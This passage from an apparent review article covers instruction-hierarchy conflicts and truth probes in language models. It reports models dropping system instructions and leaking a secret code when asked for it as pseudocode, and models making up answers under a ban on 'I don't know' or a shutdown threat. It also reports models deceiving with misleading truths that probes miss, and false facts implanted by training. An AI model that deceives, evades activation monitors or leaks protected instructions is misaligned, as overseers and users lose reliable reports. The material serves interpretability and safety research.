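A model might favour whichever instruction comes first, regardless of who sent it. To allow for this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both requirements into a single user message and measured how often the model followed the first one. They subtracted this rate from the share of conflicts in which the model followed the system message. A positive difference means that the model follows an instruction more often when it is in the system message than when it only comes first in a user message.

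| Effect of the system message | Models |
|---|---|
| Gain | Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20), Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19) |
| Little effect | Gemma-3-27B (+0.02), Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03) |
| Loss | Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26), Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29) |

Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the effect grows with model size, from −0.03 in the smallest model to +0.45 in the largest. The two Llama models, which come from different releases, show almost the same effect, though one is nearly nine times as large as the other.

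Splitting instructions across messages may explain the losses more simply than a tendency to disregard system messages. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of conflicting instructions fixed and varied how they presented it to 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. Among replies that followed one instruction or the other, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when each had its own message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared two requirements in separate messages with the same two in one message, so the split alone could have lowered the first one's share. Laddha and colleagues tested no Llama models, so whether this explains the Llama results remains unknown.

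In their own results, a policy that came first, in the system message, won only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines in Qwen 3 and 12% to 42% in Qwen 3.5. It won 63% and 76% in the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank instructions by source. In every model, when the task was to call a tool or write a file, the policy did better as labelled text in a user message than in the system message. With written reasoning off, the gap was 49 points in Qwen3-0.6B and 17 points in Qwen3-14B. The system role may not be the cause, because the chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system message, next to the policy.

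At most 3% of the replies mentioned a conflict or hedged, so a user who reads only the reply will rarely learn that the model dropped an instruction.

Other parts of a prompt also compete with instructions. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced six models more than the difference between system and user messages did. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested whether models follow an instruction after a run of earlier replies that broke it. When the required output was a fixed word or phrase, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% across 13 models with at least 12 billion parameters. A tester who asks many questions in one conversation risks the same effect, because each answer becomes an example for the next. Starting a new conversation for every question avoids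 this.

### Reading the winner from the activations

When the system and the user made conflicting demands, Llama-3.1-8B nearly always sided with the user. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes to predict which side would win from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, the average of its accuracy on conflicts the system won and on conflicts the user won. For comparison, they trained a classifier only on which requirements were in conflict, how each side phrased its demand and which side made which demand. It reached 0.80, so the activations held information beyond these features. Probes trained the same way reached 0.95 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 in gpt-oss-20b.

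If a model sometimes follows one of two conflicting instructions and sometimes the other, something in its activations must differ by the time it starts to write, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues acknowledge. Their probe predicts which instruction the model will follow, not whether a claim is true. The signal also seems to be specific to the kind of conflict. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of requirement performed at chance, on average, when predicting which instruction the model would follow in other categories.

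Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to change the outcome by steering, or adding a chosen direction to the activations as the model runs. On four of the conflicts, steering with the average of the directions from four separate probes raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system message from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%. A highly accurate probe may therefore detect information that the model hardly uses. This matters because the definition of a boundary requires the model to use the information.

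Steering experiments also need random directions as a control, because an increase after steering is hard to interpret without them. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found early signals of system–user conflicts even in a model that didn't respect the hierarchy. But steering strengthened whichever instruction the model may already have favoured, and even random directions increased compliance.

Larger models that reason in writing sometimes state the right decision in their reasoning and then contradict it in their reply. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) sorts failures into three kinds: the reasoning misses an instruction, it ranks the instructions wrongly, or it identifies and ranks them correctly but the reply still breaks the rule. In one case, the system message forbade the model to reveal a secret code, and the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode.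 The model's reasoning included the rule against revealing the code, but the reply contained the code. In another test, the system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user asked for French. With eight unrelated exchanges between the two messages, the model never replied only in English, although it could identify the conflict almost perfectly when asked directly.

### Forbidding "I don't know"

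Instructions that don't call for false answers can also lead a model to make things up. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave 11 models tasks that included unanswerable multiple-choice questions, where the right response was to decline. Some prompts ended with an instruction to answer every question and not refuse. When the prompt combined this instruction with a threat of shutdown, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from declining all the unanswerable questions to declining 15.7% of them. Its accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed.

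The threat alone had almost no effect in any model. Even without a threat, this ending and similar ones for the other tasks significantly lowered overall accuracy in eight of the 11 models. Gemma 2 2B, the one small open model, showed no significant drop.

Kumar describes the drop as a collapse in the models' ability to recognise what they don't know. Much of the drop may come from the models following the prompt. If the prompt forbids declining but only declining is scored as correct on the unanswerable questions, a model that follows the prompt has to do badly on them.

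A follow-up experiment tested eight models under five levels of pressure with questions about invented things, such as the capital of a country that doesn't exist.

| What the prompt contained | Replies that declined to invent an answer |
|---|---|
| No pressure | 87.6% |
| Encouragement to try even if uncertain | 90.7% |
| A demand for direct answers and a ban on "I don't know" | 64.7% |
| An order to answer always and never refuse | 53.7% |
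| A threat of shutdown for refusing | 51.5% |

By far the largest drop came when the prompt first forbade expressions of uncertainty, but that prompt also introduced the demand for direct answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ban. GPT-4o fell from 100% with no pressure to 95.6% when ordered never to refuse. The smaller GPT-4o-mini was already much worse without pressure, at 66.7%, and fell to 34.4%. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, and they may also differ in training.

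The scoring limits how much we can conclude from these figures. Two methods scored the answers, a program that searched for invented names and a language model acting as judge. They agreed only moderately on the geography questions (kappa 0.40) and barely better than chance on the medical, legal and technical questions (kappa 0.08), so the results outside geography are weak evidence. The experiment also used all eight models through online services, without access to their activations, so it can't show whether a model that names a capital for an invented country still represents the country as unknown.

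## Reading what the model represents from its activations

With an open-weights model, a tester can train a probe on the activations as well as read the answers. A truth probe takes the activations for a statement such as "Paris is in France" and scores how likely the statement is to be true. A boundary test relies on this score as evidence of what the model represents internally, so the tester has to know what the probe responds to before telling the model to say anything false.

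In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell showed that classifiers trained on activations could often distinguish true statements from false ones, and Burns and colleagues found truth-related directions in the activations without using labels. Marks and Tegmark then reported that a linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, could be trained on one set of statements and still work on another. The weights of such a probe define a truth direction.

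### Making a truth probe

The tester starts with true and false statements that differ in as little else as possible. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses pairs that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Testers usually read the activations at the last token, after attention has brought together information from the whole sentence. The full stop makes that token the same in both sentences, so any difference in its activations must come from what the model computed about the earlier words. When Vicidomini left out the full stop, the last token was the word that differed, and scores were slightly above chance on average even at the model's input, before any layer had processed it.

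The best layer to probe depends on the subject of the statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32, while probes for arithmetic became accurate at much later layers. Probing too late a layer can also miss the signal. In Llama-3.2-1B, Vicidomini's score fell from 0.69 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, within three layers of its peak. A tester should therefore try every layer and choose one using only the training statements.

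Most testers fit the probe by logistic regression. Poulis and colleagues used this version:

*p*(true) = σ(**w** · (**h** − **μ**)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here **h** is the list of activations for one statement (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B), **μ** is the average of these lists over the training statements, and **w** is the list of weights. The function σ turns any score into a probability. Training adjusts **w** until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0.

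A simpler method, which needs no fitting, is to average the activations for the true statements, average those for the false ones, and use the difference as the direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared several kinds of probe and found logistic regression among the most accurate. The difference of means did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse than the linear probes.

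An invented example with only two activations per statement shows how the two methods can disagree.

| Statement | True? | Activations | Difference-of-means score | Logistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy. | Yes | (3, 1) | 0 | 0.88 |
| Cairo is in Egypt. | Yes | (4, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Lima is in Peru. | Yes | (5, 3) | 4 | 0.88 |
| Rome is in Peru. | No | (1, 1) | −4 | 0.12 |
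| Cairo is in Italy. | No | (2, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Lima is in Egypt. | No | (3, 3) | 0 | 0.12 |

The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (2, 2), so the difference is (2, 0). This method therefore ignores the second activation and gives "Rome is in Italy" and "Lima is in Egypt" the same score. But the second activation is useful because it might reflect how often the city appears in the training text, which is unrelated to truth but also raises the first activation. Logistic regression can correct for this by subtracting the second activation from the first. With weights of (2, −2), every true statement scores 2 and every false one −2, which σ turns into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

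The test statements must not appear in the probe's training set. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe with 4,096 weights on 1,116 statements about cities, and a probe with more weights than training statements can usually fit even random labels perfectly. New statements on the same topic are still a fairly weak test. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, left each topic, such as cities, out of the training set in turn and tested the probe on it.

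### Scoring the probe with d′

Accuracy depends partly on how high a score the probe requires before it marks a statement as true. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well the probe separates the two classes apart from that threshold:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true statements that the probe marks as true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements that it marks as true. *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

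Suppose a probe marks 90 of 100 true statements and 20 of 100 false ones as true. Then d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84), or 2.12. A stricter threshold might give 61% hits and 3.3% false alarms. Accuracy would fall from 85% to 79%, but d′ would still be about 2.12. A probe that can't separate true statements from false ones has a d′ of 0. Rates of 0% or 100% make d′ infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to each count and one case to each total before calculating the rates.

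Many researchers instead report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and one near 0 means the probe almost always scores false statements above true ones. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 2.12 corresponds to an AUC of 0.93.

### Ruling out other explanations for a high score

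Shuffling the labels shows how high a score the procedure can produce by chance. On 45 pairs of common facts, Vicidomini's direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUC of 0.938. He then repeated the whole procedure 200 times, including the choice of layer, with "true" and "false" swapped at random within the pairs. None of the shuffled runs reached 0.938. They averaged 0.588, above 0.5 because choosing the best of many layers raises the score even when the labels are random. Shuffling the labels only after choosing the layer would not account for this effect.

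The wording of a statement may also reveal whether it is true. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested this on Marks and Tegmark's statements with a classifier that used only short runs of letters and words, without a language model. It was near chance on most sets but reached 0.97 to 0.99 on two sets of statements about which of two numbers is larger. A high probe score on those two sets is therefore little evidence about the model.

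Moving to a new set makes the comparison more informative. When Garg trained the word classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97. Garg expresses such results as the share of the available room that the probe gains:

(probe score − score from the words) / (1 − score from the words)

Here that is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94, so the wording explains almost none of the probe's success.

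Negated statements are a harder test. Vicidomini trained a direction on statements without "not" and got an AUC of 0.981 on new statements of the same kind, but 0.079 on negated ones. The probe still reliably separated true negated statements from false ones, but it scored the false ones higher. A probe that responds to whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would do this, because it would also mark "Paris is not in France" as true. Combining the directions from plain and negated statements raised the AUC on negated statements to 0.954.

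Whether this problem appears can depend on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues' probes for plain city statements labeled negated statements backwards at layers 4 to 10 but classified them well in the middle layers. The layer 4 probe scored almost perfectly on plain statements, so a tester who chose a layer by that score could have picked a probe that fails on negated ones.

The last control is for the answer the model is about to give. When the model correctly answers "true", that word is both the correct label and its next output, so a probe just before the answer may detect the word. Activations can hold information about an answer before the model states it. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* trained probes to predict models' final answers while the models were still writing out their reasoning.

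To separate truth from the upcoming answer, a tester can ask "Is this statement true?" in half the prompts and "Is this statement false?" in the other half, so that "yes" goes with true statements in one half and false statements in the other. The tester then trains one probe on truth and another on the upcoming "yes" or "no", each on all the prompts. If the activations hold only the upcoming word, the answer probe will do well and the truth probe will be at chance.

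This works only if the two labels differ for some examples in the data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares probes for what a model has inferred about the hidden state of an artificial process with probes for its next-token predictions. For one process, each quantity is a linear function of the other, so no linear probe could distinguish them. A truth probe has the same problem if every prompt in its training data leads the model to output the truth in the same words.

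### Checking whether the model uses what the probe reads

None of these controls shows whether the model uses what the probe reads. To find out, the tester can steer the model by replacing the activations **h** with

**h**′ = **h** ± α**v**

where **v** is the truth direction and α sets the strength.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) used steering to study when models take back a wrong answer without being asked to check it. Yang and Jia tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B. For example, when asked to name a politician born in New York City, a model answered "Hillary Clinton". They kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately about the facts, such as where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue writing after its answer. Llama took back 26% of its wrong answers on one set of questions and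 15% on another, and the other two models took back fewer.

Yang and Jia trained a truth probe on answers to unrelated questions. On the new answers, it predicted poorly which were correct but much better which the model would take back. They conclude that the models usually represented their wrong answers as right while giving them, although the models could state facts that showed those answers were wrong. A model may therefore pass a knowledge check by correctly stating where Clinton was born, and still represent a wrong answer as right in another conversation. A boundary test should also include a probe reading under the neutral prompt, in the same format as the later test.

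Yang and Jia obtained causal evidence by steering the models' activations. They computed the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers, then added or subtracted it at the last token of the model's answer. Shifting the activations towards "wrong" made all three models take back more than 70% of their answers, while shifting them towards "right" reduced that share to almost zero.

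Steering produced part of this effect by changing whether Llama stopped right after its answer. Without steering, it stopped there 74% of the time on the first set of questions, which left it no chance to retract the answer. Steering towards "wrong" almost eliminated these stops. So Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer to force the model to continue.

| Llama-3.1-8B with "is" added | Wrong answers taken back |
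|---|---|
| No steering | 57% |
| Steered towards "wrong" | 97% |
| Steered towards "right" | 32% |

The effect therefore went beyond the choice to stop. Further experiments traced most of it to the information attention carried forward from the answer, and a smaller part to how much attention the answer received.

What the direction represents is less certain. When steered towards "wrong", Llama retracted right answers about as readily as wrong ones. The direction could represent whether the answer is true, or something narrower, such as whether the answer needs correcting. Ordinary uncertainty is a less likely explanation, because the probe predicted retraction much better than uncertainty did.

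In six small models, Vicidomini removed the part of the neural network step's output that lay along the truth direction, in the layers just after the truth signal peaked. This raised the probe's AUC in later layers by 0.014 on average, while removing a random direction changed it by −0.0001. The effect is small but specific to the truth direction. It concerns what a probe can detect, so it doesn't show that the models' answers would change.

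### Truth directions in small models

Vicidomini tested 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, two of them instruction-tuned. He used 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection of facts such as people's mother tongues and the makers of products. The table compares a logistic probe with his single direction, which follows the main pattern in the differences within pairs. It includes both instruction-tuned models and their base models.

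| Model | Facts completed correctly | AUC, single direction | AUC, logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% | 0.616 | 0.644 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 |

These scores are lower than those for common facts partly because the models have learned less than half of the material. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logistic probe reached 0.989 on the 45 common pairs. Unless a study checks which facts a small model has learned, gaps in its knowledge can therefore lower the probe score and make its representation of truth look weak.

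Vicidomini interprets the gap between the last two columns as a sign that models use more dimensions to represent truth when they know less. The evidence is weak. A logistic probe also uses a single direction, the list of weights **w**, so the gap shows only that the main pattern in the differences isn't the best direction for telling true from false. The two methods in the Rome and Lima example disagreed for a similar reason. The gap also doesn't consistently shrink as models know more. The instruction-tuned Gemma completed slightly fewer facts than its base model, but its gap was much smaller.

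The two Gemma models show that a result from a base model may not hold after instruction tuning. Vicidomini also found a separate direction for each of 33 kinds of fact and compared across models how these directions lay relative to one another. After correction for noise, agreement between models averaged 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The instruction-tuned Gemma agreed least with the other models, averaging 0.67, while Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version agreed almost perfectly (0.98).

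The truth signal may be easier to read in parts of a layer than in the layer's full activations. Mendozza and Søgaard found their most encouraging evidence for belief-like representations at individual attention heads. In all 14 models Vicidomini tested, the attention step's contribution at the best layer gave a higher AUC than the full activations, for example 0.895 compared with 0.776 in the base Gemma-2-2B.

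A probe's truth direction is more stable for some subjects than for others. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 16 open models to separate true statements from everything else, including statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They then relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained the probes and counted how many verdicts changed. About 5% changed for city locations, 12% for medical uses of drugs and 41% for word definitions. Relabelling statements from well-known fiction, such as those about Gotham City, changed less than 10% of verdicts in every subject.

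Relabelling did not change the activations, so these figures apply only to the probes, not to whether a model's representation would persist under an instruction. They show that unfamiliar statements lie close to real ones in the activations, and that for word definitions the probe's classifications depend heavily on how the tester labels them. City locations are a safer subject for a boundary test.

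Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that truth directions arise because false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model can predict text better if it represents whether the text so far has been true. In a collection of news articles, they found that two event descriptions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false descriptions were spread at random.

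They tested the idea in a transformer with one layer, trained on sequences of two facts, such as France's capital and Churchill's nationality. In each sequence, either both answers were correct or both were random. If a share ρ of the sequences is true and there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading improves the model's prediction of the second answer by

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

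bits. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 when 99% are. The model first memorised the facts and only later came to separate true sequences from false ones. It did so by comparing the answer it had stored with the one in the text. When the two matched, they partly cancelled out, and the normalisation step, which rescales the activations, turned the smaller remainder into a more confident prediction of the next answer.

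Real models are far more complicated, and their truth directions may have other origins. But if this account is even partly right, a truth direction also reflects the model's estimate of how truthful the surrounding text is. An instruction to say false things could then shift activations along that direction without changing any stored fact.

### Where truth probes fail

A probe may stop working when the format of the text changes. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens trained probes on two instruction-tuned models of 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on plain statements worked well on short conversations that ended with the true or false claim, but poorly when more conversation followed it. Adding a closing request to consider whether the conversation contained lies greatly improved the results. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation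 the same ending. The researchers also centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which a tester can't do with a single conversation.

Even putting a question before a statement can change the direction a probe learns. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare city statements with probes trained on the same statements after "Is the following correct?" The two directions were almost perpendicular, but different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Probes can also fail on harder versions of a task. A probe trained on statements that counted cities in a list of two scored an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations for the longer lists did contain the information, but the first probe used the wrong direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites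 work that explains such failures by a range of truth directions, some general and others specific to one domain.

Adding an instruction to answer falsely changes the prompt, which seriously complicates boundary tests. If the probe's score then falls, the model's representation may have changed, or the probe may not work in the new prompt. Testers can compare the score with the one they get under a harmless instruction of similar length in the same position. They can also train a new probe under the instruction to answer falsely, which can show whether the truth is still readable along a different direction.

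Truth probes can also miss deception that uses true sentences. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) had three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 97 questions by choosing between an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading truth was that most African predators hunt antelope and zebras. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading truth 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times and Mistral-7B only 22 times.

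Berger then applied truth probes to the answers. Probes trained on plain statements marked 79% to 84% of the lies as false, compared with 47% to 57% of the misleading truths and 18% to 28% of the honest answers. In Llama, d′ works out to 1.7 for distinguishing lies from honest answers, but only 0.8 for distinguishing misleading truths from honest answers.

Probes trained on statements that follow a question in a dialogue flagged more of the misleading truths, 64% to 83%. However, a perfect truth probe would flag none of them, because the sentences are true. The dialogue probes may have been responding partly to whether a reply answers the question properly. That could be useful for detecting deception, but it makes them less suitable for testing whether a model still represents Paris as the capital of France while it answers "Lyon".

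## Testing whether the representation moves when the statement does

By this stage a tester has questions the model answers reliably, an instruction that makes it answer wrongly, and a probe that distinguishes true claims from false ones under a neutral prompt. The tester can present the same claims under the neutral prompt and under the instruction, and record the probe's score each time.

### Reading the two scores

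The table gives invented scores for two claims, averaged over several wordings. In every row, the model answers "Paris" under the neutral prompt and "Lyon" under the instruction.

| Result | "Paris is the capital of France": neutral → instructed | "Lyon is the capital of France": neutral → instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| Merged | 0.90 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.90 |
| No stable representation | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.10 → 0.50 |
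| Separate, with all scores lower | 0.90 → 0.40 | 0.10 → 0.01 |

The last row shows why the test includes a false claim. In that row, the instruction lowers both claims' scores by the same amount, measured before the function σ turns them into probabilities. A tester who looked only at the Paris claim would see its probability fall from 0.90 to 0.40 and might conclude that the representation had weakened, although the probe still ranks Paris far above Lyon. A shift that all claims share does not change the AUC for telling true claims from false ones. If the AUC stays near 1 under the instruction, the result is "separate", and if it falls near 0, the result is "merged". An AUC near 0.5 suggests that there was no stable representation, unless the probe has stopped working under the new prompt.

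The comparison is informative only for questions where the model's answer changed. When Long and colleagues told Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to be deceptive, the models still marked 92% and 79% of plain claims correctly, respectively, so relatively few of their answers had changed.

If the tester reads the activations at the claim, the instruction has to come before the claim. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a later instruction can't affect those activations, and the result will be that statement and representation are separate, whether or not the model keeps them so.

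### Predicting the answer is not reading the truth

Long and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B mark claims "True" or "False" under a neutral prompt, a prompt to be honest and judge correctly, and a prompt to be dishonest and judge incorrectly. They recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and trained a separate probe for each layer and each prompt. Each probe learned to predict the answer its prompt called for.

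That answer stayed predictable under every prompt. In Llama, a probe built to handle negation predicted it 86% of the time at its best layer under the neutral prompt and 80% under the deceptive one. In Gemma, the figures were 86% and 87%. Long and colleagues conclude that the models preserved the facts and that a later step switched the answer, though they add that their probes can't prove this causally.

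The figures would be the same if the representation had moved with the statement. The deceptive prompt always calls for the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the answer it calls for also predicts the truth if the tester reverses the probe's predictions. An accuracy of 80% shows that the activations still differed between true and false claims, which is evidence against a complete loss of the information. But it doesn't show whether the model still represented Paris as the right answer or now represented Lyon that way.

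Long and colleagues also describe a single dividing plane that predicts the answer each of the three prompts calls for, although they fitted a separate plane for each prompt. If one plane did work for all three, it would be tracking the answer rather than the truth of the claim, which doesn't change between prompts.

A fairer test would apply the probe trained under the neutral prompt, unchanged, under the deceptive one. This test can still mislead if the probe reads activations from just before the answer. In a hypothetical example, one activation is 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and another is 1 when the model is about to answer "True" and −1 when it is about to answer "False". The two always match under the neutral prompt, so training doesn't favor either one, and the probe gives both a weight of 1.

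| Claim | Prompt | Truth activation | Answer activation | Sum | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Neutral | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| False | Neutral | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| True | Deceptive | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| False | Deceptive | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

This model represents the truth perfectly under both prompts, but its scores look like those of a model with no stable representation. Training the probe on a mix of "Is this statement true?" and "Is this statement false?" prompts avoids this misleading result, because the probe then has to rely on the truth activation.

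Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to see how the prompts changed the activations. The similarity between the average features under the truthful and deceptive prompts dropped sharply at layers 10 to 16 in Llama and from layer 16 onwards in Gemma. The averages under the truthful and neutral prompts stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

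However, each average covered true and false claims together. If the instruction moved the activations for every claim by the same amount, the averages would differ a lot while true and false claims stayed as far apart as before, as in the last row of the Paris and Lyon table. The layers therefore show where the instruction affects the activations but not, despite the paper's title, where a representation of truth flips. The individual features that were active almost only under one prompt don't show a flip either, since they might represent the instruction to deceive.

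### Roles and false information in the prompt

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes trained on the truth of ordinary facts, which makes their results easier to interpret. They had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, and compared two kinds of false claim for each. The character would have accepted the "era-believed" claims, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but rejected the "era-false" ones, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing Darwin changes what the model represents as true, the probe's score for the aether claim should rise relative to its score for the Sun claim.

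A prompt describing the character made Qwen identify itself as that character in 96% of replies to questions about who it was, but the probe scores hardly moved. On a scale where 0 is the average for false claims and 1 the average for true ones, the prompt raised the scores of era-believed claims relative to era-false ones by only 0.03 in Qwen, and the difference was positive for just 9 of the 15 characters. In Llama, the difference was positive for all 15, but era-believed claims still scored close to era-false ones and far from true ones.

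Sturgeon and colleagues relied on these differences because changing the prompt also shifted all the scores together. When they put 32 biographical questions and answers about a character in Qwen's prompt, scores fell for every kind of claim, including true ones. They also tested whether a probe trained on plain text worked in a chat. In Qwen, it had an AUC of 0.99 at the layer they used. In Llama, it reached 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance in layers 24 to 30, where a tester could easily have mistaken the probe's failure for a change in the model.

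A different kind of prompt had a much larger effect. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama-3.3-70B accept 24 false facts, including one that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (350°F is typical). They had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective. They trained a truth probe on general-knowledge questions and applied it to pairs of answers, one false and one true. A pair counted as flipped only if the probe marked the false answer as true and the true answer as false. The prompts flipped most pairs, except on the least plausible facts, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

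Judging by the probe, this is the merged result. But the model gave the false answer much less often when Slocum and colleagues told it that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. It also often abandoned the false fact when another model argued against it. Slocum and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's underlying belief never changed.

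Their evidence doesn't quite establish that. The model can recompute the true answer when prompted for it later, just as it can with "Paris". The recovery shows that the model still stored the fact, but not that its activations represented the fact as true while it was giving the false answer. The probe suggests that they didn't. This distinction matters for a monitor that reads activations, because it would detect only the flipped representation.

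### What further training changes

Training changes a model's parameters, so it could alter the model's internal representations as well as its statements. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 300 in-character answers per character. For comparison, they trained other copies on bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, where a model also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. They fitted a new probe to each trained model and measured how far false claims had risen on the scale from 0 to 1.

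They also tested whether the models would stand by false claims. They wrote a claim into the conversation as the model's own reply and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

| Training | Rise in truth score, Llama-3.3-70B | Rise in truth score, Qwen3-8B | False claims defended, Llama | False claims defended, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% | 17% |
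| Harmful advice | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 43% |

In a sample conversation that Sturgeon and colleagues published on the forum LessWrong, the model playing Darwin stayed in character while withdrawing its claim about the aether, saying it was no physicist. When a model trained on harmful advice was told that experts disagreed with its defence of Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities, it repeated the defence almost word for word.

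The two rows of the table use different claims, though. The in-character row uses claims from the history of science and similar subjects. The rise in the harmful-advice row comes from denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, the two categories that moved most out of 13. Ordinary factual falsehoods, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", moved by −0.02 in Qwen. Yet the models trained on harmful advice defended false claims at high rates in every category, including this one. A model can therefore keep defending a claim that its activations still represent as false.

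The contrast is also less certain in the small model. When Sturgeon and colleagues used 4,000 examples for each kind of training, the rise in Qwen was 0.07 for in-character answers and 0.03 for harmful advice, which they regard as within the noise. With about 7,000 examples, the changes were −0.05 and 0.29.

More thorough character training had stronger effects than training on the 300 answers. In this method, the model is first trained to prefer replies that fit a written account of the character's outlook, and then trained on descriptions of itself in that character. Qwen then defended 42% of era-believed claims, about the same share as the harmful-advice model defended of its own false claims. The scores of era-believed claims rose by 0.09 relative to era-false claims, and they rose for all 15 characters. In Llama, some modern truths also began to score lower when people of the character's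 era would have rejected them.

The measured size of these changes depends heavily on the probe. Training on harmful advice turned the truth direction in Qwen so far that the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.49. For claims denying atrocities, the original probe gave a rise of 0.52 in Qwen, while a new probe gave 0.16. In Llama, after the more thorough character training, the original probe instead understated the difference between era-believed and era-false claims at layer 56, giving 0.04 where a new probe gave 0.20. Keeping the original direction but resetting the scale using the trained model's own scores gave 0.39. A tester who compares a model before and after training should report all three measurements.

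Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false fact as true. After training, the standard probe classified most of the false facts as true, as it had after prompting. Unlike the prompted models, the trained ones usually kept to the false fact when asked to scrutinise it or when another model argued against it. Training, like prompting, worked least well on the least plausible facts. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

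In a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained probes to separate false claims from true ones, with the implanted facts among the training examples. They tested each probe on an implanted fact left out of its training. The probes still detected most of the false facts implanted by documents, so a standard probe can mark an implanted claim as true even when the activations contain information that sets it apart. The probes missed the most plausible false facts, which were all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

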